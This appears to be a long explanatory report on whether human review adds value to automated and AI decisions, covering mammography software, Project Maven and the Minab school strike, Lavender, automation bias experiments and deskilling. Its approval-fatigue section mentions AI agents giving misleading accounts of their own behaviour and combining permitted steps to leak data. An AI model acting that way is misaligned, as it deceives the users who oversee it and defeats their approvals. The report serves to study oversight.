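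*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since some harmless cancers fit the same description. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the software group (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), but they present these counts as descriptive only.

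MASAI is much better evidence for software in screening than anything from the earlier period. It did not show which part of the software helped, because the same radiologists received both the risk scores and the marks. It also did not test the more radical filter, in which nobody reads the low-scoring images. There is some reason for caution about that step, because in the Norwegian comparison both versions of the program gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of the interval cancers. The other 55% or so were in the group that would have received less attention.

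### Project Maven

The US military turned to filtering because it had more drone video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which at first used AI mainly to find objects in the video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

The best-known product is now the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in the pictures, and an analyst checks the label. When the user selects a target, the system proposes and ranks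 the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to arrive, then order the strike from the same screen.

Maven therefore ranks at least two things, possible targets and the means of attacking them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets by strategic importance within the system. Choosing a weapon is closer to recommending than to filtering.

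Much of the time saved comes from routine work, such as gathering data and moving it between systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Putting those systems on one screen would save time even if the image recognition were mediocre.

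The most widely repeated measure of the gain is that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison appears to come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studies how the corps developed the system through a series of exercises. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency repeated it in 2025 and said that the smaller team could exceed the earlier performance (Breaking Defense, 2025).

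This is weaker evidence than the MASAI results. It compares 20 people in an exercise with 2,000 in a war. Probasco relied on interviews and observation and, because the system was in operational use, did not publish details of its performance. Nobody has published how many wrong targets either team selected, so the comparison covers speed and staff but not accuracy.

Army leaders also hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. Probasco describes this number as a goal, though people sometimes cite it as an achievement. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

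The available accuracy figures are old, and Maven may have improved since. According to Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A single accuracy figure combines missed targets with false ones, so it doesn't show what share of the yellow boxes are right. Camouflage remains a problem for any such filter. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets because the rest are hidden.

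### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. According to CSIS, the pace was ten times what was possible before Maven.

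It is difficult to know how much of that increase is due to the software. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets planners identified before the war. A military can spend years compiling a target list and then attack much of it in a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Maven as he describes it has a human in the loop for every strike, even though software helps determine which targets that person sees. (A revision of US targeting doctrine in April 2026 envisages going further, with systems that start actions while people monitor them.)

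### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October 2026. Officials planned to hold it until after the November US elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Their account is detailed, but nobody can yet check it against the report.

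The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. US analysts noted changes at the site in 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* explains that they did this in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

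Before the attack, staff entered the site into Maven along with many other potential targets. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the investigators concluded that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software caused the error. After the strike, the company built tools to look for such faults.

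The officials also blamed decisions that had little to do with software. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. The military had cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians, and those teams never reviewed the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

No investigation has publicly established that AI selected the school or ordered the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, despite its title. In March, unnamed sources told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. The later account is compatible with that, but adds that people left the wrong label in the database and others assumed the software would catch it.

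United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it was part of an indiscriminate attack. That conclusion concerns what the United States attacked, so it would be the same if planners had compiled the list by hand.

If the officials' account is right, adjusting a threshold would not have saved the school, because thresholds deal with uncertain scores and the database entry was definite but years out of date. A separate check might have worked, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. NDTV reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources like these and send any conflict to a person. Such software would also filter what the person sees, but it would search for reasons not to attack.

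### Forward-collision warnings

Drivers use a much simpler filter. A forward-collision warning system measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, then calculates the time left before impact:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A collision warning system sounds an alarm when the time left before a crash drops below a threshold. If a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a threshold of 2.5 seconds triggers the alarm 50 metres from the lorry. A threshold of four seconds triggers it at 80 metres, when many drivers would already be about to brake. The carmaker sets the range of thresholds, and in many cars the driver can choose an earlier or later warning.

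Crashes are even rarer than cancers in a screening programme, so equally accurate collision-warning software would give more false alarms for each correct one. Suppose a car closes in on another vehicle 10,000 times and only one of those approaches would end in a crash without a warning. Software with a specificity of 99% would give about 100 unnecessary alarms for the one that was needed. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument in 1997 in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems*, before such warnings were common in cars.

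Most drivers leave a system like that switched on. For *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues inspected cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. Front-crash systems were on in 93% of the cars that had them, while systems that warn about or correct lane drift were on in only 51%. Lane warnings can sound whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling, which happens far more often than a near-collision.

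The warnings also seem to prevent crashes. Cicchino (2017) found in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* that cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than the same models without one. The comparison was not randomised, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully. Still, a filter that is usually wrong can be worth having if a false alarm only briefly irritates the driver, who can still see the whole road.

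A driver who switches off a warning system loses the true warnings along with the false ones, but knows that it is off. Radiologists and targeting staff can rarely switch their systems off, and they may not know what threshold someone else has set. Even a correct warning can come too late, which is why carmakers added automatic braking.

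## When software recommends and a person approves

When software only selects what people see, they still have to decide what to do. At the next stage, the software also proposes an answer, which a person accepts or rejects (levels 4 and 5 on the ten-level scale). The person is in the loop for every case, but this is a safeguard only if they catch some of the software's mistakes without adding too many of their own.

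### What approval adds

Let *a* be the software's accuracy when it works alone, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. The accuracy of the two together is:

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which the program is right and the person leaves its answer alone, plus the share in which the program is wrong and the person corrects it. Suppose a radiologist corrects 40% of a program's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers. If the program is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 85.6%, which is better than the program alone. If the program is right 95% of the time, joint accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 94.2%, which is slightly worse than the program alone.

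| Software alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers overturned per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| **95%** | **20** | **28.5** | **94.2%** |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% |

As the software improves, the radiologist has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that she could wrongly overturn. She raises accuracy only while the software's own accuracy is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *f*), which is about 93% in this example. If she intervened half as often in both directions, this break-even point would not change, because it depends only on the ratio of *c* to *f*. Someone who approved every answer would have no effect on accuracy. Someone who overturned answers at random would have equal values of *c* and *f*, and would lower the accuracy of any program that was right more than half the time.

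The table holds *c* and *f* fixed, but they probably change as the software improves. A better program probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to spot. People may also check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Both effects reduce *c*. But people who trust a program more also overturn fewer of its correct answers, which reduces *f*, so the break-even point could move either way.

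Some overrides reflect a difference in aims rather than an error in the recommendation. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, point out that the managers who introduce a system and the person who approves its recommendations may have different aims. A benefits officer might reject a refusal because she cares more about hardship than her department does. In the paper's test on a standard dataset, even a limited number of overrides could change the overall results significantly. Nobody can calculate *c* and *f* for such decisions until people agree on what counts as a right answer.

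### Combinations compared with people and software alone

The largest body of evidence on how accurately people and AI decide together comes from two reviews by the same researchers. One of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

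The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
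| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | **−0.23** | **−0.35** |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The first row is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists software. The MASAI breast-screening trial also belongs in that row, because it had no group in which the software decided alone.

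A hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist approving the software's answers needs to compare the two together with the software alone. In the 2024 review, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than people alone (effect size −0.54), but the combination beat both when people were better alone (+0.46).

One experiment in the review shows both patterns. Its participants did three tasks with the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate and the two together were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. According to the joint-accuracy formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds and overturned more than 5% of its correct answers about hotel reviews.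 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The type of task also mattered. The person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although the gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant. A person writing a report can supply the ideas and leave the routine passages to the software, but in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and only one of the two answers could be used. Approving a diagnosis or a target is a decision task, so the −0.27 figure is the relevant one.

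The results behind these averages vary widely, and experiments with volunteers may not resemble work in a hospital. The 2026 review covers 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI's performance alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. Both reviews also identify the better performer from the results, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand. This makes the reviews' standard slightly too demanding when people and AI are closely matched.

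Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested more directly what happens when people can change a recommendation in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 participants, mostly students at a Swiss technical university, to predict how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject, and received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The estimate automatically became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

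The final answers were off by an average of 17.4 percentiles when nobody could change them and 18.0 when participants could. The increase in error was only about 3% and barely reached statistical significance, but a person is usually added to reduce errors. Participants who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

These people changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not approving them without thinking, but they were poor at choosing which ones to change. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes when they did adjust the worst estimates.

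One likely reason is that the participants had no information beyond what the model used. They could not see from the screen when a student had done far better than the profile suggested. A radiologist who can examine a patient's earlier scans, which the model did not use, is better able to catch its mistakes. The participants were also not experts and received no feedback, so the experiment is better evidence about casual reviewers than about professionals.

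### Automation bias and anchoring

When people follow a wrong recommendation, the cause is often automation bias. This bias can lead a person to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission).

People can make errors of omission because they look less closely at what the software hasn't flagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked less often and for less time at the images concerned, which gave them less chance to catch the software's mistake.

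Anchoring occurs when the first figure a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. If a program puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 70%, an official who would have said 40% might settle on 60% and feel that she had made up her own mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

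Many approval screens encourage anchoring. RisCanvi, a program used in Catalonia, estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. It shows officials its assessment first, with one button to confirm it and another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users agree with the program 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of its positive predictions are right.

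If officials change only 3.2% of the program's assessments, they can raise its accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and by that much only if every change is a correction. The agreement rate alone doesn't prove that officials are biased, since most of the assessments might be low-risk ones that they were right to accept.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion and which is part of *f* in the formula. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own judgement.

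### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how much incorrect suggestions mislead radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms by BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

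The last column of the table combines the results for the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions using the joint-accuracy formula. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Joint accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
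| Very experienced | 82.3% | **45.5%** | 71% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Overall, their ratings were about one percentage point more accurate than the suggestions alone, while the other two groups' ratings were less accurate than the suggestions. In this experiment, the very experienced group would have stopped improving on the suggestions once about 72% of them were correct, so a program only slightly better than the simulated one would have chosen categories more accurately without them.

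That conclusion is too harsh to apply directly to hospitals. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same treatment, so some of the "wrong" ratings would have done no harm. After ten correct suggestions, the simulated program also started making mistakes without warning, and it made them unusually often. The study compared how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well they would have done with none.

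In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI software. Some of the scans contained harmless features that the software wrongly marked as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal 63% of the time without the software and 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

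Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. But in both experiments, more experienced staff were somewhat less likely to be misled when the software was wrong. This is a problem for hospitals that hope software will let junior staff do senior staff's work, because junior staff are the least able to spot its errors.

### Military identification experiments

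Researchers have much less evidence about how soldiers respond to AI recommendations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simple targeting task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft.

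After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the adviser either had been tested extensively or was still in training. The advice was actually right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they gave in when the advice contradicted them. Random advice would contradict a participant only about half the time, and participants had little reason to switch when the advice agreed with them. If they never switched in those cases, they gave in to roughly 46% of the contradicting advice.

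People with a middling knowledge of AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and estimated how often they switched to match the AI. People with the lowest scores did so 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn explain the peak as a form of overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. However, the differences are fairly small, and the experiment did not vary how much participants knew.

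Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't identify an aircraft has good reason to listen to an adviser who has apparently been extensively tested. Switching is automation bias only when the person had enough information to know better.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, and the public group did so in 23%. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public group hardly distinguished between the two.

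The researchers suggest that military education helps people rely on AI appropriately, although they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need less advice. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. In any case, taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is very different from approving a strike.

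### Lavender

The Israeli military has used software called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that personnel spent about 20 seconds checking a recommendation before approving it. The Israeli military denied using the software in this way.

Twenty seconds is enough time to compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, as the participants in the military experiments did, but not to reassess the intelligence behind a recommendation. A person working that quickly can correct only the errors visible on the screen, such as a name that doesn't match a photograph. Checking 1,000 names takes one person under six hours at this pace, but about 167 hours, or a month's work, at ten minutes each.

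Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, the important human decision was how much confidence to require, and it was made before anyone saw a name. An officer who follows a rule to accept any match above a certain confidence level will approve the same people whether the review takes 20 seconds or ten minutes.

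The two explanations are compatible. A lower threshold produces a longer list of names, which leaves less time for each unless commanders assign more people to check them. More time and more reviewers would help if haste was the problem, but if the threshold was too low, commanders would have to accept less uncertainty.

Joint accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, which is a weakness when lives are at stake. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them (invented figures that match the 90% row of the first table). With the same *c* and *f* as before, reviewers would remove 40 of the people wrongly listed and 27 of those correctly listed. Accuracy would rise only from 90% to 91.3%, but reviewers would have prevented attacks on 40 wrongly listed people. Many people would want that check even if it lowered joint accuracy. Reviewers would still have approved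 the other 60 people who were wrongly listed.

### Approval fatigue

Software agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent asked to fix a fault in a website might read files, change the code, install other software and run tests. Developers often make the agent ask the user's permission before certain steps. Users who receive many requests may stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

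Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. If each takes 30 seconds to check, the user spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. A user who approves everything unread saves that time and is still right 99.5% of the time. A user who catches 40% of harmful requests would be right more often only if they wrongly refused fewer than about one in 500 safe ones.

Accuracy is again a poor guide to what the user should do. Refusing a safe request may waste a minute, while approving a harmful one could delete a company's files, so the user should refuse anything doubtful. But on most days careful checking turns up nothing, and the user has other work to do.

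An approval request can also leave out information the user needs to judge it. Permission to read a customer database and permission to send an email may each be reasonable, but an agent that does both could leak the data. To notice this, the user has to remember earlier steps and understand the agent's plan. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers instead treat the plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so a user who relies on them may approve something quite different from what happens.

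Much of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from users' own reports, and data on how often they approve harmful requests would be useful. The explanation is still plausible. Doctors face a similar problem with drug-safety warnings, except that people who ignore a permission request usually click "yes" instead of dismissing it as a doctor would a warning.

Agents also turn a problem of volume back on the user. People often adopt them because they work faster than a person could. If every step needs approval, the agent has to wait for the user, and the user is under pressure to approve quickly. (Long periods of supervising software may also erode the skills that a person needs to check it.)

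### Remedies

One remedy for anchoring is to have people record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. For example, a radiologist would rate a mammogram, see the software's rating, and then decide whether to change her own. She would have to look at the whole image first, and the hospital would have a record of every disagreement.

Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the software's advice has had mixed results. Participants in the military experiments recorded an answer first, and many still abandoned it for random advice. Radiologists using early computer-aided detection also made their own judgement first, with little benefit. Recording a judgement first ensures that a person forms their own opinion, but they may still give it up too easily.

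*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* looked at why trainee radiologists revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital could therefore ask anyone who changes a rating to point to the feature on the image that persuaded them, which would make it harder to defer to the software without looking again.

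Recording a judgement first also takes as long as working without the software. That may be acceptable if the aim is to catch more cancers. If a hospital bought the software because it had too many scans and too few radiologists, this step removes most of the time saving. The hospital could require it only for the most serious or uncertain cases, but would then depend on the software to identify them.

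Dratsch suggests three simpler remedies, according to the Radiological Society of North America: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the first two is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 review did find that people improved more when the AI explained its answers, but it compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

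Warnings do not reliably stop people from following bad advice either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

For software agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses at important points, helping users catch up on what the agent has done, training them to recognise fatigue, and rotating the people who supervise. Asking for fewer approvals might help more. An agent could go ahead without asking when a change is easy to undo, and request permission only when it is hard to reverse, such as sending money. The user would then be out of the loop for most steps but have more attention for the dangerous ones. Someone would have to classify the steps correctly beforehand, including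 those that are harmful only in combination.

People and software can also divide the work so that each does the part it is better at. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and software in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant. In the 2026 review, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't. That result is also exploratory, but it fits the finding that people add most where they outperform the software.

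In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that such remedies focus on the professional who uses the software and neglect the person the decision affects. A prisoner may know that his risk assessment relies on a wrong address or an old conviction. If he can see and challenge the assessment, he may catch errors that even a careful official would miss.

An organisation that relies on human approval could measure what its reviewers contribute. It could mix cases with known answers into their ordinary work, include some with wrong recommendations, and count how many errors reviewers correct and how many correct recommendations they overturn. An override rate can't show this, because it counts both together. The planted errors would need to resemble the software's real mistakes, since reviewers who catch obvious errors may still miss plausible ones.

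## When software acts and a person watches

Software that needs approval doesn't act until a person gives it. At the next stage, the software acts without waiting, while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead. This stage includes level 6 on the ten-level scale and live supervision of a machine that keeps acting.

Acting by default is sometimes safer than waiting for approval. If an air-defense battery needs permission to shoot down an incoming missile and nobody answers, the missile will land. Acting by default makes sense where delay does more harm than a wrong action, or where the person watching can reliably stop wrong actions.

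### The time budget for a veto

To stop a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. The veto works only if all four fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time available to step in ends before the harm occurs, at the last moment when stepping in still helps. For example, a car might be steering itself at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry it has failed to detect. The driver needs three seconds to take over, and the breakdown of those seconds used here is invented but plausible.

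| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the lorry | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| Understand that the car isn't slowing | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| Decide to brake | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Move a foot and press the pedal | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| **Total** | **3.0 s** | **92 m** |

Hard braking on a dry road then takes about another 67 metres, so the driver needs 158 metres in all. If the lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, the car would reach it in 4.9 seconds without braking, but the driver has to start braking within 2.7 seconds to stop in time. A driver who needs three seconds to take over hits the lorry at about 39 km/h. A driver who was already watching the road and needed 1.5 seconds would stop with 37 metres to spare.

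Each of the four steps can also fail outright. If a person gets each one right nine times in ten, they stop only about 66% of the machine's errors. This share is *c* in the joint-accuracy formula for approvals, and for a watcher it can't exceed the share of errors they notice in time. An alarm shortens the first step, but software can raise one only for a problem it has detected.

### Ironies of automation

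Psychologists described these difficulties long before self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers may automate an industrial plant because people are unreliable, but still leave the operators who supervise it the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These usually include dealing with the machine's failures.

Her argument affects every step of the veto, including noticing that something is wrong. She cites experiments from the 1940s and 1950s as showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm must therefore monitor the display, but then nobody is watching for a faulty alarm. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

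Operators need time to understand what a process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to suddenly take over from an automatic system starts without that knowledge. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

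Judging a computer's decisions is even harder, because the computer can weigh more factors than the person checking it, and do so faster. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why a person's judgement should determine which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls the human monitor's task impossible.

Controlling a process by hand requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, just when a fault demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

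The paper is mainly an argument, with little data of its own. Its claim about vigilance is also too strong, because people in those early experiments missed more signals over time but still noticed most of them. A gradual decline is still serious when the one signal that matters may come in the tenth hour.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If a plant can shut down cheaply, it should do so automatically. If a failure leaves several minutes to respond, a person can work out what is happening, but if it leaves only seconds, the response has to be automatic. Where that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. For the cases in between, she recommends regular practice, on a simulator or by running the process by hand for part of each shift. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they have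 the least experience of failures.

### Watching and understanding

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach an answer. Some people had more control over the decisions than others. After the system failed, the researchers measured how long people took to decide without it. They also measured situation awareness, which is how well someone understands what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

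After the software failed, slower decisions went together with lower situation awareness, and people who had kept more control lost less of that awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. A laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose a long-established skill, so the result suggests that watching weakens performance well before skills fade. It also means that making sure someone watches the screen won't fully solve the problem.

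Endsley and Kaber looked at more ways of dividing the work in a 1999 follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation was working, they benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. A designer who judges such a system by its normal running will therefore miss its main weakness.

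### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The best-known recent evidence on fading skills comes from medicine. It concerns software that supports a doctor's decisions rather than acting by itself, but it bears on how well people perform without automation. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after doctors had become used to it.

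The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

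But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

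The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% without AI in the same period but fewer than the 28.4% before the software arrived. In earlier randomised trials, similar software raised the rate by about eight percentage points. Both later figures could be low because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the software changed how doctors worked in general.

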